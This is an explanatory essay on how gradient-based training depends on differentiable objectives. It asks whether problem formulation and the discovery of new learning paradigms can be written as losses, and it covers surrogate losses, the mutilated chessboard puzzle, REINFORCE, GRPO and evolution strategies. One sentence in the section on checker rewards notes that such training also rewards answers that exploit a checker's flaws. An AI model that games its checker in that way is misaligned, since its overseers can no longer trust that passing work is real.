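# Differentiable objectives and the parts of intelligence that are hard to write as loss functions

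## What does gradient-based training need from its objective?

Engineers train almost all modern neural networks with gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little until the outputs improve. Gradient descent uses the slope of a score to determine which way to change each parameter, so a small change in a parameter must produce a small, measurable change in the score. One argument about the limits of artificial intelligence is that gradient training cannot produce some parts of intelligence, such as picking a good problem to work on or inventing a new way to learn, because they seem hard to express as a score of that kind. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what exactly must have a slope.

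### How a network learns

Training starts with a loss function, a formula that gives a number for how badly the model did on some examples. Lower is better. Each parameter has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly and all the others stay put. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

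w_new = w − η·dL/dw

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss, dL/dw is the slope, and η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size. If the slope is positive, raising w would increase the loss, so the rule lowers w. If the slope is negative, the rule raises w, and if it is zero, w stays the same. A training program repeats this step many thousands of times, usually measuring the loss on a small random batch of examples each time.

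A network is a chain of simple operations with the loss at its end. The chain rule gives the slope of the whole chain as the product of the slopes of its links. For example, if increasing w by 1 increases an intermediate quantity by 3, and increasing that quantity by 1 increases the loss by 2, then increasing w by 1 increases the loss by 6. Backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer, starting from the loss and working backwards. It reuses the products it has already computed, so a single backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that this procedure also trains the units in the middle of a network, which came to represent useful features of the task.

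The slopes, or derivatives, matter because they make it practical to train models with many parameters. Without them, a program can only try parameter values and check the resulting loss. As a rule of thumb, Blondel and Roulet (2024) write in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, this kind of search works for fewer than about ten parameters, while methods that use derivatives can handle billions.

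The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model of about 8.94 billion parameters whose weights are still updated by subtracting a step size times a direction from their previous values. An optimizer named Muon computes that direction by transforming the gradient. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), Muon has become the main optimizer in the leading open mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their parameters on each word) released since 2025 with published recipes. A loss can also combine several objectives. The 8.94-billion-parameter model's loss adds several terms, including one for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and another for predicting the next "concept", a larger unit.

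### A score without a slope, and its replacement

Suppose a classifier with one parameter, w, computes p = σ(wx), where x is the input, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If x = 1, the true label is 1, and w starts at −0.5, then p is about 0.378. Since p is below 0.5, the classifier wrongly answers 0.

The obvious score is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here the loss is 1, and it stays 1 if w moves to −0.49 or −0.51, because the answer is still wrong. The slope is therefore 0, so the update rule does not change w. The loss does fall at w = 0, but in a single jump, which has no slope. More generally, as Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the derivative of such a score is zero wherever it exists, so methods that follow first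 derivatives cannot optimise it.

Unlike the 0–1 loss, cross-entropy works in this case. It is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is about 0.974. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to w is the product of three rates. The loss changes with p at about −2.65, p changes with wx at about 0.235, and wx changes with w at exactly 1, so the slope is about −0.622. With η = 1, one step moves w from −0.5 to about 0.122 and raises p to about 0.53, so the classifier now answers correctly.

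| | w | p | 0–1 loss | Its slope | Cross-entropy | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | 0.378 | 1 | 0 | 0.974 | −0.622 |
| After one step | 0.122 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.634 | −0.469 |
| After two steps | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | −0.356 |

The second step leaves the 0–1 loss unchanged, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the right answer rises. Although the two losses measure different things, engineers minimise the cross-entropy to improve the 0–1 loss. A differentiable loss that stands in for the score people care about is called a surrogate loss. Zhong (2025) notes in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that most learning algorithms optimise a surrogate, typically because the target loss is too hard to compute with or lacks a property such as differentiability.

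For two-way classification, minimizing a convex surrogate loss (one whose curve never bends downwards) also minimizes the error rate, whatever the data, if and only if the loss has a negative slope at the boundary between the two answers. Frank restates this result from 2006 work by Bartlett and colleagues. Cross-entropy meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2 at the boundary. For smooth surrogates of this family, Zhong proves a square-root law, under which cutting the surrogate's distance from its optimum a hundredfold cuts the guaranteed bound on the error rate's distance from its own optimum only tenfold.

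Such guarantees have limits. The 2006 result assumes that the learner can pick any function, which no actual network can do, and much of Zhong's work is on bounds for restricted sets of functions. If an adversary can slightly alter each input before it reaches the classifier, no convex surrogate works for every possible set of data, although Frank considers the known failures rather atypical. So a network can be trained for a metric that has no slope, but somebody has to check separately how good the surrogate is.

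### Loss, metric, reward and objective

Practitioners use several words for scores, and not always consistently. A loss is a formula whose value training lowers. A metric is any score people use to judge a system, such as the share of emails a spam filter sorts correctly, whether or not it has a slope. A reward is a number that reinforcement learning attaches to an action or an output, and there are ways to train on it even if it isn't differentiable. Objective is the general word for whatever somebody is optimising. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* treats "loss function" and "objective function" as synonyms, as is common, and notes that maximising a score is the same as minimising its negative.

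Another gap between the training objective and what people want is that the loss covers only examples already collected, while a spam filter is meant to sort emails that have not arrived yet. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, writes in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that "we don't have access to the function we want to optimize". A spam filter trained with cross-entropy thus relies on two substitutions, using a smooth loss in place of the error rate and old emails in place of new ones. Domingos adds that because the objective is only a proxy, a good solution to it may work better than the optimal one.

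### What has to be differentiable

Gradient-based training needs a training signal that has a usable slope with respect to the parameters at almost every setting of them. The world, the task and the metric people finally use to judge the result need not be differentiable. For example, words are discrete, but a language model can train on them because the probability it gives each word changes smoothly with its parameters.

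Gradient-based training needs a usable slope, which is a stronger requirement than differentiability. The 0–1 loss in the example is differentiable almost everywhere, since it has a slope at every value of w except one, but it is useless for training because that slope is always zero. A slope can also point the right way but be too small to be useful. *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the case of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that older networks used between their layers, whose slope is only 0.0013 at an input of 4.

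The one-parameter classifier has the same problem if w starts at −8, where the model is confidently wrong. The slope of squared error, (1 − p)², is about −0.0007 at that point, so with η = 1 training takes roughly 1,500 steps to reach a correct answer. Cross-entropy has a slope of nearly −1 there and takes nine steps. Both losses are differentiable and reward the right answer, so the designer also has to consider how well each one trains the model.

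Gradient-based training does not require smoothness. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs 0 for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its graph has a corner at 0, where no single slope exists. ReLUs still did better than the smooth functions used before them. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall the discovery that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train as "an unexpected and pleasant surprise."

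Software handles the corner by assigning it a fixed slope, normally 0. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), Lee, Yu and colleagues showed that an earlier step in the chain may send every input to the corner, so the usual defence, that an input almost never lands on exactly one point, is not a proof. They also proved that standard software computes correct derivatives for almost all inputs, across a class that includes nearly every function in deep learning. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019), Bolte and Pauwels found that some networks do hit the corner in practice and developed a theory of why backpropagation still works there. Traoré extended that theory to a wider class of functions made of smooth pieces in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*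 (2026).

In exact arithmetic, the choice of slope at the corner has no effect on training, with probability 1, but it can affect training when computers round. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on the same data from the same starting point, using a slope of 0 at the corner in one and 1 in the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, the copies were identical until the 65th step, when one unit's input was computed as exactly zero and they diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic, they stayed identical. The usual slope of 0 was also the most stable setting, so the corner is a harmless exception under that default.

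### Three choices in every training run

A gradient determines very little about a learning system. Domingos divides any learner into representation (what the system can represent), evaluation (what counts as better) and optimization (how the program searches among the possibilities). In the worked example, someone chose σ(wx) as the model, cross-entropy on a given label as the measure of success, and gradient descent as the way to search for w.

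If the formula cannot fit the data, neither a better loss nor a longer search will help. Suppose the label should be 1 both for x = 1 and for x = −1. The classifier σ(wx) needs a positive w to get the first case right and a negative w to get the second right, so no value of w works for both. The formula has to change, for example to σ(wx + b), which classifies both cases correctly when w is zero and b is positive.

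Gradient descent handles only the search part of learning, and it is one of several search methods. Domingos lists it beside greedy search, beam search and others that don't need gradients. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of questions about it, is typically built by greedy search. At each branch, the program picks the question that yields the most information about the answer, then moves on.

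In an ordinary training run, people make the first two choices before training starts. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its successor, and an evaluator decides whether to keep each one. A change may affect any of the three choices. The evaluator is anything that scores a candidate, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a trained judge or a person.

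## What is the argument that some parts of intelligence cannot be written as loss functions?

An AI system that improved itself without human help would have to choose its own representations and its own measures of success, and some writers doubt that gradient training could ever teach it to. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. Current AI systems learn by gradient descent.
2. Gradient descent needs a differentiable objective.
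3. Problem formulation (deciding which question to work on and how to represent it), the design of metrics for new tasks and the discovery of new learning paradigms have no such objective.
4. So gradient descent cannot train a system to do these things.
5. So AI can improve itself only by optimising what people have already specified.

A learning paradigm is a general way of making systems learn, such as supervised learning from labelled examples. The five steps are a reconstruction from several writers who had different reasons for their claims, and none of the writers below defends all five.

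The undated essay *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* accepts the first two premises. It says that gradient methods need small changes in input to produce small changes in output, and that much of the world doesn't behave that way. But it predicts that evolutionary search will get around the problem, so it doesn't reach step 5.

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) comes closest to the full argument in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He holds that people do all the difficult work in AI, that the machine only adjusts parameters, and that "not all problems can be solved by parameter adjustment". But his reasons concern how problems get their structure, not whether the objective is differentiable.

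Richard Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, defends a version of step 5. He calls AI's part in building new models "assisted optimization" because people still choose the objectives and check the data. He bases his argument on the limits of training data and on the models' lack of contact with the world that language describes. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a related conclusion because he thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow.

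### Path problems and insight problems

In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat divides problems into two kinds. In a path problem, such as chess, the solver is given a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and must find a route to the goal. Gradient descent also solves path problems, since each update is a move through the space of parameter values and the loss shows whether the move helped. An insight problem doesn't come with a starting state, goal or set of moves. The solver has to find a useful way to represent the problem, and solving it is often quick after that.

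In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and you must work out how many to take out to be sure of a matching pair. The answer is three, because there are only two colours. The ratio is irrelevant, though it makes the problem look like one about probability. On a path problem, Roitblat writes, the solver can usually tell how near the goal is, and most machine learning depends on that. On an insight problem, the solver often can't easily tell whether they have made any progress until they have nearly solved it.

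Roitblat's 2025 paper lists what people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task, the measures of progress, the choice of problems and even the prompt. It lists only one contribution from the machine, which is adjusting parameters by gradient descent. In Domingos's terms, people supply the representation and the evaluation. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

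Roitblat illustrates the argument with Bongard problems, visual puzzles that show two sets of six drawings and ask what feature one set shares and the other lacks. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a passable job on them by changing the task. He pretrained the network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, and it then only had to choose which of two images matched a set. Roitblat credits most of the system's intelligence to Kharagorgiev.

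That seems a fair account of who did what in that system, but it doesn't show that a machine could not have done Kharagorgiev's share. Roitblat often claims less than that. In *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, a 2021 TechTalks review of his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, he told the reviewer that "we don't have any method for generating those representations, goals, and optimizations". This is a claim about the state of the art, which new results can overturn. His 2025 paper also predicted that generative models would be unable to solve insight problems with no known answer. That prediction looks wrong at least for mathematics, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

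"Representation" also has two senses here, the features a network forms internally and the way its task is framed. TechTalks quotes Roitblat as saying that deep networks do not learn their own representations, because a network's structure determines which ones it can derive. Structure does limit the possibilities, but training determines which of them the network learns, and the middle units that Rumelhart and colleagues trained came to represent features that nobody had specified. Roitblat's stronger point is about the framing of the task, as when Kharagorgiev turned an open question into a choice between two images.

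### Simon on problems without structure

Herbert Simon considered much the same difficulty half a century earlier, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), and came to the opposite conclusion. He listed the characteristics of a well-structured problem. A machine can apply a definite test to a proposed solution. The solver can represent the start, the goal, the states between them, the possible moves and any relevant knowledge. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation accurately predicts the effects. All of this takes only a practical amount of computation.

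Simon thought very few problems meet this standard. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but no program can compute it, so programs maximise an approximate score instead. A proof checker provides a definite test for proofs in formal logic, but proving a theorem still fails the standard if the solver needs an idea from outside the terms in which the problem was stated.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test for a good design and no complete list of alternatives, which could include a geodesic dome or walls of ice, and discovers the requirements along the way. When thinking about heating, the architect recalls or looks up an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, the coldest weather to expect and the heat loss through the walls. Designing the heating system is then a fairly well-structured problem, although designing the whole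 house is not. Simon proposed that a machine could work in the same way, alternating between solving the current problem and retrieving information that changes it.

Simon therefore accepted part of premise 3. He agreed that problems mostly arrive without structure and that "much problem solving effort is directed at structuring problems", but he saw no reason to think that AI would need a new kind of process to structure them. Some people said that all the real work lies in the structuring. Simon and Allen Newell had replied that, if that were so, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed the four decades of research that followed and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all problems, though they apply differently as structure weakens.

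The architect example shows that a task can lack a score at the start and have several by the end, because the tests appear during the work. However, Simon says little about where a representation comes from if nobody has stored it. The architect looks up heating standards that other people wrote, but a retrieval system can't look up an idea that is in neither its memory nor its library.

*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) outlines a possible answer from the psychologist Robert Weisberg. In his view, a solver tries a familiar approach, fails, restructures the problem in response to the failure and tries again, perhaps for several rounds. Insight would then result from ordinary analytic steps. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that each step has a score.

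### The mutilated chessboard

Roitblat's main example of an insight problem is a puzzle about dominoes. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 that remain. John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a test for proof programs, and in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) he conjectured that it would be very difficult for them.

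One approach is to search through the placements. A full chessboard has more than 12 million coverings, and the search has to rule out every candidate on the reduced board because no covering exists. McCarthy (1999) reported in *Creative Solutions to Problems* that a program by Mark Stickel solved the 8×8 board in 5.3 seconds on a Pentium.

Larger boards are much harder for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) reports that no solver at the 2018 SAT Competition could solve the 19×19 or 20×20 board within 5,000 seconds. Many such solvers are based on a reasoning rule called resolution. Dantchev and Riis proved that the length of any resolution proof grows at least exponentially with the width of the board, so faster computers would let these solvers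 handle only slightly larger boards.

The colours of the squares show that no covering exists. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The argument is just as short for a 1,000×1,000 board, where removing the corners leaves 500,000 squares of one colour and 499,998 of the other.

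McCarthy calls a solution creative if it uses concepts that are absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge around it. Colour qualifies, because the puzzle is the same on a plain grid. Shmuel Winograd of IBM found another proof that uses only odd and even numbers. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, and the same reasoning applies to each row below. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore the sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. By the same argument along the columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

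A computer contributed to another proof. Two horizontal dominoes stacked one above the other cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering with the horizontal pair can therefore be changed to use the vertical pair, so a program can leave out the horizontal version. By ruling out this pattern and a similar one, Heule and colleagues produced a proof for the 50×50 board in about a second. They had noticed the pattern in proofs generated by one of their own solvers, where it stood out because it took so little space. The solver was not especially good at the puzzle, and people had to recognize that the pattern mattered and apply it to the whole board.

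Later solvers have gone further with better representations. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a baseline solver handled two of five validation cases, and the best specialised version handled all five. Another version, which recovers the checkerboard structure from the formula, handled three. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) uses extended resolution, which lets a proof define variables that the problem didn't contain. This is close to a formal version of McCarthy's idea of creativity. For boards of 380×380 and above, the proofs are smaller than the formula that states the puzzle.

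### What loss would have rewarded the colouring step?

Suppose a system works on this puzzle alone and nobody yet knows that colour matters. An obvious loss is the number of uncovered squares. Laying dominoes along the rows puts three in the top row, three in the bottom row and four in each of the other six, for a total of 30, and leaves two squares uncovered. No placement leaves fewer, so the loss can't fall below 2. That looks like near success on an impossible task. Colouring the squares doesn't change how many are uncovered, so this loss doesn't reward that step.

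The failed attempts contain a clue. Thirty dominoes cover 30 squares of each colour, so the two squares left over always have the same colour. Someone who compared many failures might notice that the leftover squares are never adjacent and wonder why, much as Weisberg describes. The loss omits this clue because it counts only how many squares are left over, which is 2 each time.

Another candidate scores a complete and valid proof 1 and anything else 0. McCarthy writes that defining the colours is a creative step but "doesn't give the solution by itself". The solver must still count the squares and compare the totals, so the score is still 0 right after the colouring step. A third candidate is the number of steps left in the shortest possible proof. That number would fall sharply once the squares had colours, but calculating it requires already knowing the shortest proof.

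None of these losses could have identified the colouring step as progress at the time, but the first person to try colouring had no such score either. People try an idea and find out later whether it helped. As Roitblat points out, colouring also solves many other tiling problems. A system scored only on finished proofs could therefore learn from many of them that colouring is worth trying. It would still have to come up with the idea once before any score could reinforce it, so the puzzle raises a real difficulty about first discoveries.

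### Three readings of the claim

Saying something "cannot be written as a loss" may mean that its score has no derivative, that it has no score at all, or that no dependable score is available in advance.

| Reading | Example from the chessboard | Does step 4 follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The score has no derivative | A checker marks a proof valid or invalid, with nothing in between | No, because training can use a surrogate or a reward |
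| No score exists | Nobody has an agreed measure of how good a question the puzzle was | Yes, if no judgement of any kind could serve as a score |
| No dependable score is available in advance | The value of colouring becomes clear only when the proof is finished | Only in part, because training can use the later result |

If the objection is about derivatives, premise 3 is true of many tasks but is not much of an obstacle, because engineers can train with a surrogate loss, as they do for spam filters, or with a reward. Premise 2 is true only of the signal that reaches the parameters.

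If no score exists, the argument becomes much stronger. It then rules out reinforcement learning and evolutionary search as well, because both require a way to tell which of two candidates did better. But premise 3 becomes much harder to defend, because researchers do judge whether a question was worth asking, and they can test a new learning paradigm by training systems with it. Such judgements may be slow, inconsistent or mistaken, but they still count as scores, even when a person makes them. A defender of this reading would have to show that no judgement could serve as a score. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) takes a more radical position, describing agency and cognition in its subtitle as "fundamentally not computational". If that is true, the problem lies with algorithms in general and has little to do with differentiability.

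The argument fits the chessboard best if it means that no dependable score is available in advance, and this reading also fits the history of AI. Roitblat counts backpropagation itself as an insight. Researchers knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems than networks with one, but they had no algorithm to train them. It would have been hard to write a score for "steps towards backpropagation" at that point, although the value of the idea was easy to measure later. On this reading, gradient descent can't reward such a step when it happens, but it can use the outcome afterwards and learn from earlier discoveries of the same type. The conclusion about self-improvement is therefore weaker. Progress would be slow and wasteful wherever results take a long time to arrive, but people would not necessarily have to specify everything first.

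### Where the argument changes its meaning

*Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* starts from functions without usable slopes, but its list of things that make the world "non-differentiable" also includes partial information and feedback that is rare or late. These make learning harder too, but they are different problems from the lack of a usable slope. You find out how far you have thrown a ball only when it lands, yet the distance varies smoothly with the angle of the throw. A quiz answer can be marked immediately, and the mark still jumps from wrong to right. The essay proposes comparing many complete strategies by their long-term outcomes. This assumes that somebody can score the outcomes, which is inconsistent with claiming that no score exists.

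Roitblat's argument shifts between problems that have no score and problems that can be scored only once a solution is complete. The chessboard puzzle has an exact test, since a proof is either valid or not, and only progress towards a proof is hard to measure. With climate change, people disagree about what the problem is and, in his view, cannot definitively determine whether a solution has worked. He uses both examples to show that parameter adjustment has limits. A method that could learn from results that arrive late would help with the chessboard puzzle but might not help with climate change.

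The argument moves from gradient descent in step 4 to AI systems as a whole in step 5. A trained language model can write a program, run a search or send a proof to a checker, and none of these is gradient descent. *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* itself gives the example of AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which neural networks help produce candidates. Step 5 therefore needs the further premise that whatever a system does outside gradient descent also stays within what people have specified.

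Pickering offers some support for that premise. He writes that people set the objectives, and that they select and validate the data outside the model. This describes how developers work. To argue that it is also a limit, he adds that models trained on their own output reinforce their errors. But he says this happens "without sufficient external correction", and a proof checker or a test suite can supply such correction without a person judging each output.

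## Can gradients train a system on a score that has no derivative?

The argument's second premise is that gradient descent needs a differentiable objective. A surrogate loss can provide one, as with the spam filter, but often nobody can write a suitable surrogate. For example, a computer program passes its tests or fails them, and no obvious smooth formula measures how close a failing program came to passing. Reinforcement learning keeps the pass-or-fail score and differentiates the model's output probabilities instead.

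### Differentiating the model instead of the score

Suppose a model picks one of several actions at random. It picks action a with probability π(a), and that action earns a fixed reward R(a). The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over many picks:

J = Σ π(a)·R(a)

If a parameter w changes slightly, the probabilities change, but each R(a) remains the same number. The slope is therefore

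dJ/dw = Σ R(a)·dπ(a)/dw

The reward appears only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate it. A model with few actions could use this formula directly. A language model has far too many possible answers to add up, so the sum has to become an average over answers the model actually gives. The chain rule helps here. The slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), which means that dπ(a)/dw equals π(a)·d log π(a)/dw. Substituting this gives

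dJ/dw = Σ π(a)·R(a)·d log π(a)/dw = E[R(a)·d log π(a)/dw]

where E is the average over actions drawn from the model. To estimate the gradient, a training program draws an action, gets its reward and multiplies the reward by the slope of that action's log-probability. Actions that earn more get a larger push upwards.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called rules of this form REINFORCE and proved that, with a single step size, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. Other fields call the method the "likelihood ratio method" or "score function estimator" (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, 2019). (The "score function" here is the slope of the log-probability, not the reward.) The reward can be a black box, but according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*,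 samples must be easy to draw from the model and the slope of the log-probability must be available.

### Two actions, worked through

For example, a model with one parameter, w, might pick the first of two actions with probability p = σ(w) and the second otherwise. The first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, so the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p). At w = 0, each action has probability 0.5 and the slope is 0.25.

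The program doesn't have this information, so it has to estimate the slope from samples. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for the first action and −p = −0.5 for the second. A single sample therefore gives a slope estimate of 0.5 if the model picks the first action and 0 if it picks the second. Each estimate is wrong on its own, but their average is the correct slope, 0.25.

Subtracting a fixed number from the reward, called a baseline, reduces the scatter:

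| Action drawn | Reward | Slope of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

With the baseline, every sample gives exactly the right answer. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero and the baseline doesn't change the average. Williams proved this for any baseline that does not depend on which action the model drew.

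The agreement is perfect in this example because there are only two actions, so finding out that the second is bad also shows that the first is good. With a million possible answers, one failure gives very little information about which of the others to prefer, and the estimates stay noisy. The average over all possible batches is still correct, but, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, the estimate from any single batch can differ from the true gradient. The noise can be bad enough to ruin the result. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a system that used this estimator to learn to divide sentences into grammatical trees. By one measure of consistency, its trees varied about as much as random ones.

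### Rewards from a checker

A common use of this method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples, and contrasts them with preference tuning, in which a model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. The tests and checks have no derivative with respect to the answer. An exact-match check, for example, goes from pass to fail when one character of a correct sum changes.

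A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Say the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's number. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for those in the other six, with a limit on how far one update can go.

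Giving a whole answer one number is crude, since a wrong answer may contain many good steps, but the practice has a long history. Williams extended REINFORCE to tasks where a single reward arrives at the end of a sequence of steps. REINFORCE then adds up the slopes for all the steps and multiplies the total by that reward.

The same method can reward a model for proposing problems as well as solving them. It also rewards whatever the checker accepts, including answers that exploit the checker's flaws.

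### When success is rare

Suppose the first action in the worked example has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The true slope is now about 0.001. Without a baseline, a single-sample estimate of the slope is 0 on an average of 999 draws out of 1,000 and 0.999 on the other one. The standard deviation of these estimates is about 32 times the true slope. The first reward takes about a thousand attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts will all fail.

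GRPO has the same difficulty. In a group of eight answers, the chance of at least one success is about 0.8%. If all eight fail, their scores all equal the group mean, so the group contributes no gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that REINFORCE-style methods in general, including the one it proposes, get no gradient when every answer fails.

A high reward doesn't help a model learn if every answer gets it. A judge that gives 0.9 to everything the model is likely to write is no more useful for training than one that gives 0 to everything. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward is small, and reports that Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps, doesn't fix the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*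 (2025) extends the result to training that also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether a model can learn a task when none of its attempts earn a reward. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. They trained it with a standard algorithm and with three others designed to get more out of sparse rewards, by crediting individual steps, rewarding progress or encouraging variety. All four finished with a success rate of zero. On a smaller network with three branches of three nodes, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, all four learned the task.

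Adding easier examples worked. With an equal share of five-by-five networks in the training data, the standard algorithm learned the ten-by-ten task with no other change. Two other kinds of easier example did not help with the hard task. Networks with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and stop, and networks with very short branches taught it to look the answer up in the list.

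One of the failures shows that a model can fail to learn even when the reward varies. For the method that rewards progress, Prakash and Buvanesh used helper models that could already solve most of the hard networks. These gave a non-zero signal on at least half of the steps, but the trained model still solved nothing and often repeated the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too unlike the model they were supposed to guide.

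Partial credit can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model faced programming tasks on which none of its sampled programs passed every test. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, and the model began to improve, although fewer than 1% of its programs passed them all. They then switched to a pass-or-fail reward, and the model went on to solve nearly all of the tasks. This method needs a score with intermediate values, which a test suite provides but the verdict on a mathematical proof doesn't.

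### Discrete steps inside a network

Sometimes the final loss is differentiable, but the network makes a discrete choice before computing it, such as which of several components to use. A small change in the inputs to that choice usually leaves the choice unchanged, so backpropagation gets a slope of zero there and the layers before it learn nothing.

The straight-through estimator applies a discrete step, such as rounding, as usual when the network runs, but backpropagation treats the step as if it had copied its input unchanged. For example, if the step rounds 0.7 up to 1, and raising the output by 1 would raise the loss by 2, backpropagation passes back a slope of 2. The true slope is 0, because a small change to 0.7 doesn't change the rounded output. The gradient estimate is therefore biased, but engineers accept it because it takes little compute and is often good enough to train on.

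The Gumbel-softmax estimator replaces a discrete choice with a smooth one. If you add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's log-probability and pick the option with the largest total, you select each option with the correct probability. The estimator keeps the noise but gives each option a share instead of picking one. If two equally likely options draw noise of 0.8 and 0.3, their shares are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.993 and 0.007 at a temperature of 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the shares closer to a real choice but make the slopes noisier.

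Both methods require everything after the choice to be differentiable, so they can't be used when the only score comes from a test suite. The score-function estimator still works in that case, for both discrete and continuous choices, but *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that its variance can be high.

### Evolution strategies

REINFORCE puts the randomness in the model's actions. Evolution strategies put it in the parameters, and then the model doesn't need a derivative either. The program makes N copies of the model, adds a different set of small random numbers to the parameters of each, and scores every copy. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

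w_new = w + α·(1/N)·Σ Zₙ·εₙ

Here εₙ is the random change made to copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the step size.

The method works on the 0–1 loss, where gradient descent failed to train the one-parameter classifier. Suppose w starts at −0.5 again, and each copy of the classifier adds random noise to w with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 84% of the noisy copies are wrong, but only about 79% would be wrong at w = −0.4. The average loss of the copies therefore has a slope, about −0.48 at w = −0.5, and gradient descent on this average with a step size of 1 makes the classifier correct after two steps. In practice, the program has to estimate the slope from a limited number of copies.

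Evolution strategies can train language models with billions of parameters, although researchers long assumed that so many parameters left too many directions to search. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters this way, using only 30 copies of the model per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, against 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings with the same number of training evaluations. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, and to no more than 0.5% with GRPO.

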